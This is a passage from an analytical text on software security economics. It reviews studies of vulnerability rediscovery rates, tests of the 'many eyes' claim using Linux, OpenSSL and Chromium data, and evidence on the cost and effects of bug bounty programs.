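Under the k/t law, OpenBSD code that had already gone through years of use and an extensive security audit should have yielded far fewer flaws per line than new code, but the densities over four years were nearly the same. The new code may have been better written, or it may have replaced parts of the system that few people cared to examine. Counts of reports can't distinguish these explanations without a record of the hours people spent looking for flaws.

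## Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws, 2005 to 2017

Researchers can reduce the number of flaws in a product without hindering attackers, because a fix affects them only if they already know of the flaw or would have found it. The value of a fix therefore depends on rediscovery, which occurs when a second party independently finds the same flaw.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a program that people will go on using for ten years. If attackers have a 1% chance per year of finding any given flaw, the chance that they would have found this one in time is

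1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

If attackers have a 20% chance of finding a flaw each year, their chance of finding it within ten years is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. To deny attackers one flaw that they would have found within a year, researchers have to fix five flaws at that rate, or 100 if the rate is 1%. In Rescorla's example, announcing a flaw is worthwhile only if attackers have at least a 91% chance of finding it themselves. They reach that chance after about 11 years at 20% a year, and after about 240 years at 1%.

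### Two people reporting the same flaw to Microsoft

Rescorla had thought rediscovery rare enough to ignore. Ozment tested this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw. The bulletins can show a rediscovery only if it happens between the first report and the patch, since people have little reason to report a flaw that Microsoft has already fixed.

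Microsoft listed 288 flaws and credited someone for 182 of them. Where it credited more than one person, Ozment checked their published reports or emailed them, and counted the discoveries as independent if at least one of two reporters, or at least two of three, said they were. Fourteen flaws, or 7.7% of the 182, met this standard. The yearly rate ranged from 6.6% to 8.5%.

Including the 106 flaws with no credited finder would lower the rate to 4.9%, but bulletins without credits can't show whether a second person found the flaw. Some of the 14 may also be pairs of similar flaws that Microsoft treated as one. Ozment thought the count was more likely too low, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and usually issued a patch within three months.

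A rate of 7.7% in three months would come to 27% a year if it continued, but it probably wouldn't. Ozment's explanations for rediscovery mostly involve people looking in the same place at the same time. Researchers use similar tools, and when somebody describes a new type of flaw, many of them look for examples. Between August and October 2004, they published 22 flaws in image-processing software. Ozment's result refutes the claim that rediscovery is negligible, but it doesn't show how often the second finder is an attacker, because attackers don't report the flaws they find to Microsoft.

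### Duplicate reports for Chrome, Firefox and Android

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, applied a similar method to far more records. They counted how many reports of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL had a duplicate. In the first version, released in July 2017, they had more than 4,300 records and concluded that 15% to 20% of flaws are found at least twice within a year. They combined this with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA keeps for its own use, and suggested that rediscovery of flaws that the US government keeps secret might account for up to a third of all the zero-days that people catch attackers using each year. A zero-day is a flaw for which the vendor has issued no fix, usually because it does not know of it.

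Herr and colleagues had published their data, and Dave Aitel checked it on the blog CyberSecPolitics (2017). He went through the 468 Chrome records with duplicates, out of 3,397. Most of the duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program very many generated inputs and checking for failures. ClusterFuzz had repeatedly filed the same bug under different reports. Aitel thought that only 45 records were genuine duplicates, those with a number in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and put the true rate at 1.3%. That is probably too low, because he counted only duplicates with a CVE number but divided by all the records, with or without one.

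Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, conceded the error about Chrome. They also withdrew the NSA claim, since nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which flaws the agencies want. A first recount gave a rate of 6% to 9% for Chrome. For the full revision in October, Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, kept only flaws in the version released to ordinary users, and required reports from two different parties. They threw out one pair of supposed duplicates, for instance, because the first turned out to concern unrelated software and nobody could reproduce the second. The revised figures were:

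| Software | Years | Serious flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Some disagreement remained about what to count. The revised figures still include flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found. Herr and colleagues defend including them because attackers can run fuzzers too. That seems right, but it means that part of the rate comes from flaws that machines find easily. In a second post, CyberSecPolitics objected that almost all the Android duplicates Aitel had examined were in Stagefright, Android's media library. In 2015, researchers had announced a flaw there that let an attacker hijack a phone by sending it a message. Later finders knew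 where to look, so their finds weren't fully independent, and the Android rate may reflect heavy searching in one library more than the system as a whole.

Other errors make the rates too low. People stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, criminals never report it, and vendors often fail to record that their own staff had found it first. The OpenSSL figure omits the best-known rediscovery, that of Heartbleed, a flaw that could leak a website's private keys. It had been in the code for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only the researcher.

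The rates are also not really yearly rates, because patching ends the count for each flaw. Of the Chrome flaws, 6.9% had a second finder within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. The share barely grew after three months partly because of patching. If Google had left the flaws open, more people would presumably have found them.

### A private stock of zero-days

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had access to the kind of flaw that is missing from public records. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) collected between 2002 and 2016 by a private group they call BUSBY. They determined which of the underlying flaws had become public by March 2016, and when. They considered the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold.

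The median overlap after one year was 5.76%, so in a typical year outsiders found and disclosed about one in 17 of the flaws in the stock. It was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after its flaw was discovered. The range of 5.4 to 8.8 years that Ablon and Bogart give as the likely life of any given exploit can only describe the uncertainty in that average, because a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

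If a stock lost a steady 5.76% of its exploits a year, they would last about 17 years on average, much longer than the reported average life. One reason for the gap is that 5.76% is a median, and the overlap varied so much between years that a few years of high overlap could shorten the average life considerably. An exploit's life can also end without a rediscovery, for example when the people who found the flaw publish it themselves. For an attacker planning several years ahead, the average life is probably a better guide than the median overlap.

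RAND's rate may be too low as a measure of how often attackers hold the same flaws, because it covers only flaws that became public. Jason Healey of Columbia University, in an article by The Intercept (2017), pointed out that critics of government stockpiles worry about other governments and criminals, who also keep their finds secret. If BUSBY and a foreign agency both held a flaw and neither disclosed it, the RAND study would count no overlap. The rate could also be too high, because a victim who noticed an exploit in use might report the flaw without anyone having searched for it.

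The sample is also small. Herr and colleagues note that RAND had reliable dates for only about 127 exploits, or nine per year of the study. RAND did not publish the data, so nobody could check it as Aitel had checked the Chrome records.

### Why the rates differ

Herr and colleagues' yearly rediscovery rates for Chrome and Android are two to four times RAND's, but their three-month rates of 9.5% and 20.2% are 11 and 23 times RAND's. Rediscovery in the public records is concentrated in the first weeks, as one would expect if a new release, tool or conference talk sends many people to the same code at once. If public researchers simply searched harder than RAND's data suggest, the ratio should be about the same over both periods. BUSBY's researchers may have found their flaws when few others were looking at the same code.

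Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws than people who publish, and use different methods, since fuzzing often turns up different flaws than reading code by hand. Someone who wants to keep a flaw secret has good reason to avoid those a fuzzer would find. But Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw, such as its type or whether the source code was public, that clearly predicted how long it would last. They studied so few exploits that they could have missed a real effect. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew about them.

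The studies also measure different things, because each takes its percentage of a different list of flaws. Suppose researchers fix 1,000 flaws in a product in one year, attackers hold 50, and ten flaws are on both lists. Then 1% of the fixes remove a flaw the attackers hold, and the attackers lose 20% of their stock. RAND estimates the second percentage, but the value of a single fix depends on the first. Herr and colleagues measure neither, since in their data both finders of a flaw usually report it.

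The k/t law produces the same pattern when attackers search much less than defenders. Suppose defenders have searched a program for five years, with attackers putting in one hour for every 100 of theirs. In the next year, the defenders will find

1/(5 + 1) ≈ 17%

of the flaws that attackers have just discovered. But the chance that attackers already hold a flaw the defenders have just discovered is 0.05/5.05, or 1%, and the chance that they will find it in the next year adds only about 0.2 percentage points. Even a high overlap in RAND's sense would therefore not bring p anywhere near the 91% in Rescorla's example. It would show that searching by defenders wears down the attackers' stock, which his calculation for a single flaw leaves out.

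Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate of rediscovery may mean a product has so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one, in which case each fix adds little protection. But it may also mean the flaws are very hard to find, perhaps because people have already removed the easy ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the probability of rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concludes that finding and patching them makes it difficult for attackers to find more.

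An attacker can also guard against rediscovery by keeping spare exploits. Suppose a group has three exploits for the same program, each using a different flaw, and the flaws are rediscovered independently. The chance of losing all three within a year is about one in 5,000 at RAND's rate and one in 125 at 20% a year. Over five years without any new finds, it rises to 2% at RAND's rate and 30% at the higher one. Ablon and Bogart likewise conclude that a few backups may be enough. These estimates are too low if the three flaws are in the same part of the program, because news of one flaw there, as with Stagefright, can bring in researchers who find the other two.

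## Tests of the many-eyes claim, 1997 to 2022

Supporters of open source software have long argued that publishing code brings in more people to look for flaws. Raymond (1997) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He contrasted programs that a small group builds in private, like a cathedral, with the "bazaar" of the Linux operating system, whose creator, Linus Torvalds, treated his users as fellow developers and sometimes released more than one new version a day.

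Raymond's slogan "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus's Law, comes from the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. It is the informal version of his claim that if a project has enough co-developers and beta-testers, who try out unfinished releases, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". Torvalds had objected to an earlier wording because the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and he thought finding it was the harder part.

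Raymond's main argument is that debugging requires little coordination. Fred Brooks had warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because they all have to coordinate with each other. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred people form 4,950. Raymond replied that people hunting for bugs need to talk only to whoever collects the reports, so a hundred of them can work in parallel. Each brings different tools and habits, which makes it more likely that one of them will find a given bug easily. He also compared this to the finding that the average opinion of many observers is more reliable than one observer's. That comparison is weaker, because only one person needs to spot a flaw, and averaging would hide what that person found.

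Eric Raymond argued that if the many-eyes claim were false, Linux, which so many people had altered, should have collapsed under undiscovered bugs, yet it ran for months or years without a crash. But that record shows only that people had removed the bugs that ordinary use triggers. According to university course notes titled *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, Nikolai Bezroukov, an early critic, objected that many eyes don't necessarily find security bugs.

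People have since used the slogan to support three different claims:

- People find more of the flaws in code that more people read.
- Code that more people help to write has fewer flaws.
- Open code ends up with fewer flaws than closed code.

Raymond mainly argued for the claim about readers. Researchers have mostly tested the claim about writers, because projects record who changes the code but not who reads it.

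### Files that many people have changed

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested the many-eyes claim against the opposite worry, that too many contributors make code less secure. They studied the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as shipped in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. For each source file, they counted the people who had changed it before release, then checked whether anyone had reported a vulnerability in it afterwards. Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the work on the programming language PHP and on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and added 18 months of newly found kernel vulnerabilities.

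Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, brings the three projects together. The figures cover files that somebody had changed in the 16 months before release for the kernel and the 24 months before release for the other two:

| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed before release | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a vulnerability reported later | 284 | 44 | 67 |
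| Average developers per file, vulnerable files | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average developers per file, other files | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average changes per file, vulnerable files | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Average changes per file, other files | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

In all three projects, vulnerable files had more developers than other files. Meneely put the threshold for "many" at six, and Williams (2020) reports that files changed by six or more developers were four times as likely to have a vulnerability. Under 3% of the kernel's files had a known vulnerability, so even at four times that rate, about nine in ten files with six or more developers would have no known vulnerability.

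The table suggests that the number of changes to a file, rather than the number of developers, may explain its flaws. Vulnerable kernel files had 2.3 times as many developers as the others and 3.6 times as many changes, and the gap in changes was also wider than the gap in developers in PHP and Wireshark. Every change is a chance to make a mistake. A large or difficult file needs more changes, and more people are likely to make them. The statistical test compared vulnerable files with the rest on one measure at a time, so it can't separate the effect of the number of developers from the effects of the amount of work or the size of the file.

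Meneely left out of the analysis about 3,800 kernel files that had not changed in the 16 months before release, although 21 of them turned out to be vulnerable. That is a rate of about 0.5%, roughly a fifth of the rate among changed files. Perhaps the old code was safer after years of testing, or perhaps nobody was examining it. Meneely was careful to call files without a reported vulnerability "neutral" instead of safe.

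One of Meneely's measures seems to support Raymond. He linked two developers if they had changed the same file in the same month, then looked for files that connected groups who otherwise worked apart. Vulnerable files more often connected groups in this way. He took this as support for Linus's Law, since groups that share more of their work see it from more angles. The finding supports Brooks about equally well, because two groups that hardly talk to each other are also likely to make inconsistent changes.

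The number of reviewers is a closer measure of how many people read the code. In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) studied Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser, where other developers review changes before they go in. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have a vulnerability, even after accounting for file size. File size alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but developers may have called in more reviewers for changes they already thought were risky.

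The same bias affects every study of this kind. Code that handles untrusted input attracts more developers, reviewers and people hunting for vulnerabilities, so it will have more *known* flaws even if the extra reviewers remove some. These studies are good evidence that having many contributors doesn't make a file safe, but poor evidence that it makes the file less safe. Varian's point that the most careless programmer can determine whether code has a vulnerability gives some reason to expect that it does.

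### Heartbleed and the missing readers

Raymond's many-eyes claim depends on how many people read a particular piece of code, which can be a tiny fraction of the people who use it. Suppose one reader in a hundred would notice a certain flaw. With 300 readers, the chance that somebody notices is 95%, but with two readers it is 2%, even if the program has a billion users. Users who don't look at the source are a poor substitute for readers. Raymond (2002) admits in a chapter he added to his essay that they tend to report only surface symptoms.

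Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) argued that the law probably holds if qualified people inspect all of the code for security problems. Microsoft sold closed software and had an interest in pointing out how demanding this condition is, but OpenSSL later provided a good example of the difficulty.

Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that two parties had found within days of each other, became public on 7 April 2014. It let attackers read passwords and private keys. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites estimates that 24% to 55% of popular websites using HTTPS were exposed. OpenSSL was also the default encryption library on Android, and manufacturers shipped more than a billion Android devices that year.

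Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project had two main developers, neither of them full-time, and received about $2,000 a year in donations. It had no policy for handling vulnerabilities and nearly 1,500 unresolved issues. The code was hard to read, which discouraged newcomers, and 51 people had contributed changes in more than sixteen years. Automated checking had lapsed too. The developers had fixed several bugs that Coverity, a commercial code-scanning tool, found in 2006, but they stopped mentioning it in their notes in January 2009 and did so again only a month after Heartbleed.

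Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* reports how Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, explained why such flaws kept turning up in open source code if Linus's Law was true. He said that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". This defense makes the law hard to refute, since any missed flaw can count as proof that too few people looked. Testing the law requires adding readers to a neglected project and seeing what they find, which is roughly what happened next with OpenSSL.

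### OpenSSL after the money arrived

The Linux Foundation set up a fund for neglected but critical projects, and the fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. From July 2014 a core member had to approve every change, and from 2017 two people had to. The number of monthly changes more than tripled. The team also deleted about a tenth of the code, including support for obsolete machines and insecure old protocols, and increased the number of automated tests from fewer than 50 to 152.

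Walden counted the vulnerabilities that people reported before, during and after this work:

| Period | Vulnerabilities reported | Per year | Average severity (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2013 | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Only five of the 91 OpenSSL flaws reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were older, so at the end of 2013 the library had at least 86 vulnerabilities in addition to the 64 on its public record. Judged by that record, it would have seemed fairly safe.

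The yearly counts are just as misleading. People reported an average of 7.0 vulnerabilities a year in the four years before Heartbleed, almost exactly the same as in 2017 to 2019. The code was full of flaws in the earlier period, but few people were looking for them. In the later period, paid developers, outside auditors and automated tools were all checking the code, and dozens of flaws had just been removed. Walden concluded that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of a project's security, and that a low number may only mean that nobody is trying to find them.

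The jump in reports also gives a rough measure of the missing effort. As people find flaws and fewer remain, an hour of searching can't become more productive unless the searchers improve. Reports of old flaws rose about fourfold compared with the four years before, so search effort, adjusted for the searchers' skill, must have risen at least fourfold.

It is harder to tell which part of the change mattered, because money, publicity, staff and new tools all arrived within months of each other. The number of contributors rose from 51 to 554, but 331 of the newcomers made only one change each. Only sixteen vulnerability reports record how the flaw was found, and all sixteen name fuzzing. Only one report credits the auditors paid by the Linux Foundation's fund. A small paid team and its fuzzing tools may therefore have helped more than the larger crowd of contributors. Walden studied a single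 project, where only one developer agreed to an interview, and other projects might have responded differently to the same money.

### How long flaws last in open code

Raymond expected people to characterize problems quickly. Li and Paxson tested a similar claim in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, using 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open source projects. They estimated each flaw's minimum age from the newest line that its fix changed, as Shi and colleagues did for one of their two estimates.

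Even on this cautious measure, a third of the vulnerabilities had been in the code for more than three years. In the median project, the typical flaw had lasted at least 438 days. One flaw in Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, was over 21 years old. The four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found is higher partly because Li and Paxson's method gives only a minimum.

A flaw's severity had almost no correlation with its lifespan (−0.06), but its type made more difference. Buffer overflows, the family that includes stack overflows, lasted a median of 781 days. SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip database commands into a web form, lasted a median of 230 days. Li and Paxson suggest that these had shorter lives because thousands of visitors to a website may stumble on a problem there, and because the code responsible is often small and easy to reason about.

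The effect of popularity is less clear. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated that flaws lasted much longer in OpenSSL than in Chromium. This fits the many-eyes claim, since Chromium had Google's staff and outsiders who were paid to report flaws, while OpenSSL had almost nobody for most of its life. But Chromium is also a younger project, which limits how old its flaws can be.

None of this shows that closed code does better, because outsiders cannot trace the history of its flaws in the same way. Much of the published comparison has come from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. According to ServerWatch's *Do More Eyeballs Mean More Secure Code?*, Coverity had found fewer defects in open source software than in proprietary software, while its competitor Fortify thought open source developers needed to take secure development more seriously. Coverity had also used a US government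 grant to help 250 open source projects reduce their bugs. If its comparison included those projects, that help may partly explain the result.

Counts of reported vulnerabilities are also a poor way to compare open and closed programs. Li and Paxson avoided comparing projects by raw counts because researchers choose what to investigate and what to report, and the OpenSSL record shows how much this can distort the counts. A fair comparison would have to match open and closed programs for size, age, number of users and hours of searching, which are almost never recorded. Anderson's theorem gives no reason to expect either kind to be more secure in general, only in particular cases.

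The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the many-eyes slogan. When more people who can recognize security flaws search a piece of code for them, they find more. Publishing the code makes this possible, but projects usually have to recruit these readers through salaries, audits or bug bounties. The evidence on people who write the code points against the popular version of the claim, though how much the code changed may explain most of that evidence. It is still unclear whether open code ends up safer than closed code.

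### Fixes that warn attackers

Attackers can read open code too, and they can look for flaws in the fixes instead of searching all of it. A fix usually appears in a project's public change history at once, but most users get it only with the next release. Li and Paxson compared the date of each fix with the date the flaw was first announced. Nearly 70% of the fixes came before the announcement, and more than half came over a week before. Over a third of the vulnerabilities that projects had already fixed stayed unannounced for more than a month. During that time, an attacker who follows the project's changes can learn of the flaw while almost every user is still exposed.

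The delay between a fix and its announcement more often affects serious flaws, because developers fix those first. Projects had fixed 88% of high-severity vulnerabilities by the time of the announcement, compared with 59% of low-severity ones.

An attacker still has to pick the security fixes out from a program's other changes. Li and Paxson tried to train a program to do this from developers' descriptions of their changes, but couldn't make it accurate enough because security fixes are so rare. In a random sample of 400 changes, about a third fixed bugs, and 6% of those bug fixes concerned security, or about one change in 50. But the median security fix altered only seven lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, so somebody who knows the program could read all 50 changes in an afternoon or so. Finding an unknown flaw in the whole program would normally take far longer.

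Anderson had expected slow patching to undermine his theorem. Open projects also have the problem that a fix shows attackers where to look while users' copies are still vulnerable. The problem is milder for closed-source vendors. Attackers can compare a program before and after an update, but by then users can install the update.

Announcing a flaw before there is a fix can leave users exposed for weeks. Of the vulnerabilities studied, 21% were announced this way, and over a quarter of these were still unrepaired 30 days later. Li and Paxson preferred the practice of the Internet Systems Consortium, which maintains BIND, a program that translates website names into network addresses. The consortium keeps security fixes private until shortly before the announcement, but warns its customers and the makers of operating systems that include BIND. Outsiders can't check the fixes while they are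 private. Li and Paxson estimated, from a sample of 50 cases, that about 7% of security fixes fail to close the hole completely. The typical incomplete fix in their sample took half a year to correct.

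## What bug bounties show about crowds, 2013 to 2026

A project that cannot attract enough skilled readers can pay for them through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, started one in 1995, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla now have their own, and companies such as HackerOne run them for other organizations. Bounty programs keep better records than most open source projects because the organizer has to know who found each flaw, when, and how much to pay, but they have almost no record of people who searched and found nothing.

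### How a bounty works

The organizer publishes a list of prices and the program's scope, which covers the products that outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw that count. *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015) includes protection from prosecution in its definition of a bug bounty, since breaking into someone else's system is otherwise usually a crime.

Google has separate bug bounty programs for Chrome, Android, its open source software and other groups of products. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), Google's engineers judge each report's quality and the severity of the flaw, then pass any real problems to the teams responsible. Most reports don't lead to a bug. The published price is a maximum, and reviewers may pay less if the attack is hard to carry out.

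Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so researchers have a reason to report quickly and to look where others don't. Public programs accept reports from anyone, while private ones invite selected researchers, which reduces bad reports but also the variety of people searching.

### Cheaper than an employee

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Employees and other sources found the rest.

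Google got over two and a half times as many flaws for its money as Mozilla because it paid by severity. Most of its rewards were $500 or $1,000, with a few of up to $10,000, while Mozilla paid a flat $3,000. The comparison is a little unfair to Mozilla, since Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome, and critical flaws are worth more.

SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports the study's finding that bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 a day for Firefox, compared with roughly $500 a day for a browser security engineer. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in the released version of Chrome, more than the 263 flaws its most productive in-house researcher had found.

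These costs cover only the rewards, not the time employees spent checking reports. Bounty hunters also did much of their searching unpaid, because they earned rewards only for finding flaws. Most people who received a reward received only one, and Finifter and colleagues found that bounty hunting typically pays less than a full-time job. Google and Mozilla each hired at least three of their regular bounty hunters.

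Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's data and found support for the claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programs, so independent confirmation would be useful.

### How far one researcher gets

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) used bounties to test Brady and colleagues' idea that every tester brings a different environment to a piece of software. Maillart and colleagues collected dated rewards from 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne. Another 45 public programs didn't disclose enough detail, and HackerOne didn't publish the number of private ones.

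Their model follows one researcher in one program. After each find, the researcher has a chance β of making another. The chance of making at least k more finds is then β^k, and the chance of stopping after exactly k is

β^k(1 − β).

If β is one half, only one researcher in 32 makes five more finds. Each reward is Λ times the previous one, and carrying on stays attractive only if the rewards grow as fast as the chances shrink. With β at one half, they have to double each time. Maillart and colleagues compare this to the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin for a pot that doubles with every head and takes the pot at the first tail. The expected winnings have no limit, yet few people would pay much to play. Bounty hunters are worse off than the player, because every attempt takes them time.

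In the bug bounty data that Maillart and colleagues analyzed, the frequency of a researcher's k-th find in a single program fell as k^(−1.85), while the total reward grew as k^1.40. They multiplied the two to get the expected payoff, which fell as k^(−0.45), so the payoff at the tenth find was 35% of the payoff at the first. When they counted each researcher's finds across all programs, the expected payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19. This gives researchers a reason to take the easy flaws in one program and move on to the next.

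These curves compare different people, however, so they do not show that one person's search gets harder. In the model, a researcher's chance of another find stays at β, and few people reach a high k because each has to succeed many times in a row. The data don't fit a constant β either. The share of researchers with more than x finds in a program falls as x^(−1.63), so about a third of those who pass five finds also pass ten, and about a third of those also pass twenty. If β were constant and a third got from five to ten, only about a tenth would get from ten to twenty. Researchers who have already found many flaws are therefore the most likely to find more, probably because they are more skilled or more committed.

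Maillart and colleagues also conclude that each researcher's contribution is limited, but they put the limit at about 40 finds in the text and about 400 in the graph's caption. A limit of 400 would have little effect, since only nine of the programs had 90 or more rewarded finds in total.

### Why twice the crowd finds twice as much

Across the 35 programs, the number of flaws found grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers, so a program with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many finds. This appears to contradict the k/t law, under which searching the same program ten times as much adds only 2.3 times k flaws.

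The comparison is across programs, though, and large products with many flaws and generous rewards attract more researchers. The researcher count also comes from reward records, so it probably leaves out people who found nothing. If everyone counted has at least one find, the number of finds is bound to grow roughly in step with the number of people. The exponent doesn't show what would happen if one program doubled its crowd.

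Within programs, the rate of finds also typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined. It fell as t^(−0.4), much more slowly than k/t, so a program in its hundredth week still had about 40% as many finds per week as in its tenth. Bugs may have been running out more slowly than k/t predicts, or new researchers and new code may have kept up the supply of finds. Nobody recorded the hours spent searching, so the data can't separate these explanations.

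Some of the decline came from people leaving for newer programs. In the simplest of Maillart and colleagues' regressions, each program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing program. Older programs lost fewer reports than younger ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In the regression that allows for fixed differences between programs, the loss falls to zero when a program is about 16 months old, and after that launches appear to bring it extra reports. That is hard to believe, and a straight line is probably too simple a description of how the loss changes with age.

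### One person for 100 hours or 100 people for one

The value of a crowd depends on how much its members differ. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and any one researcher has the skills to notice only ten of them, with a 2% chance per hour of finding each. Someone who searches for 100 hours finds on average

10 × (1 − 0.98^100) ≈ 8.7.

If 100 people search for an hour each and all of them can notice the same ten flaws, the total is again 8.7, because the program gets the same search from different hands. If each of them can notice a different random ten, any given person has a 0.2% chance of finding any given flaw, and the crowd finds

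100 × (1 − 0.998^100) ≈ 18.

| Who searches | Flaws found in 100 hours in total | Flaws found in 1,000 hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 8.7 | 10 |
| 100 people who notice the same ten | 8.7 | 10 |
| 100 people who each notice a random ten | 18 | 84 |

The crowd's advantage over a single person grows over time, because one person runs out of flaws they can see. The share of duplicate reports gives some idea of whether a program's crowd has varied or identical skills. Each crowd makes about 20 reports in the first hour. About 11 are duplicates in the crowd with identical skills, compared with two in the varied crowd.

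The example assumes that everyone is productive from the first minute. If it takes an hour to learn how the program works, the 100 people find nothing and the lone researcher still finds 8.6 flaws. Maillart and colleagues advise organizers to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping the ones who have done well. This could be a mistake for complicated software such as curl, a free program and library for transferring data. Harry Sintonen found 25 of the first 69 flaws that earned a reward in curl's bounty, and the top five of the 27 people paid found 44. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says the best finders understand the protocols and the code and look for inconsistencies between them, and some run their own fuzzers on parts that the project's fuzzers have missed.

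### What a higher price buys

The top rewards in Google's main bounty program hardly changed from 2013 until July 2024, when Google raised them. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after, using 957 confirmed vulnerabilities reported by 487 people.

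The program received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month, an increase of roughly a third. Wang and colleagues measure the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in the average reward. The elasticity was 0.21, so doubling the rewards would bring in about 20% more flaws. For the most sensitive systems it was 7.2, as finds rose from one every three months to more than three a month. The 7.2 estimate is based on about six flaws before the change and 20 after it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. Two Google programs that had not changed their rewards saw no significant change in finds. But Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may account for some of the increase.

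The number of newcomers didn't rise much. The extra finds came from a small group of very productive new researchers and, for the most valuable flaws, from veterans who began looking for them. Other large companies hadn't raised their bounties, so researchers may have shifted some of this effort away from those companies' programs.

The number of flaws found in the most sensitive systems rose tenfold within months, and Google's software can't have become ten times as buggy in that time. The number of bounty reports therefore depends on the size of the reward as well as the number of flaws.

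### Flaws that never reach the vendor

People who find a flaw can also sell it to exploit brokers, who resell flaws, sometimes to people who want to use them. Finifter and colleagues noted that underground prices were far higher than the browser bounties. A vendor's records don't include these sales, so a bounty program may look successful while the most valuable flaws are sold elsewhere.

Bennett Haselton argued in Slashdot's *Bug Bounties Don't Help If Bugs Never Run Out* that whether bug bounties help depends on how a flaw's black-market value compares with the "infinite bug threshold". This threshold is the amount of spending that will always turn up another flaw, however many the vendor has fixed. If the threshold is higher than the black-market value, a vendor that matches the black-market price has to buy only a limited number of flaws before attackers give up. If the threshold is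 lower, attackers can always find another flaw worth having, so fixing any particular one makes no difference.

Under the k/t law there is no fixed threshold, because every hour of testing makes the next flaw more expensive to find. Suppose k is 100, the next flaw currently takes $1,000 worth of work to find, and criminals would pay $50,000 for it. To raise the cost of finding a flaw to $50,000, researchers have to bring the total searching to fifty times what it has been so far, and they will find

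100 × ln 50 ≈ 390

flaws on the way. The work is worth about $5 million, but a vendor that pays $50,000 for every flaw spends nearly $20 million. Ozment had proposed a cheaper method, an auction in which the reward starts low and rises until somebody reports a flaw. Haselton's threshold thus turns into a question of budget, and vendors who keep adding code have to keep paying.

### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

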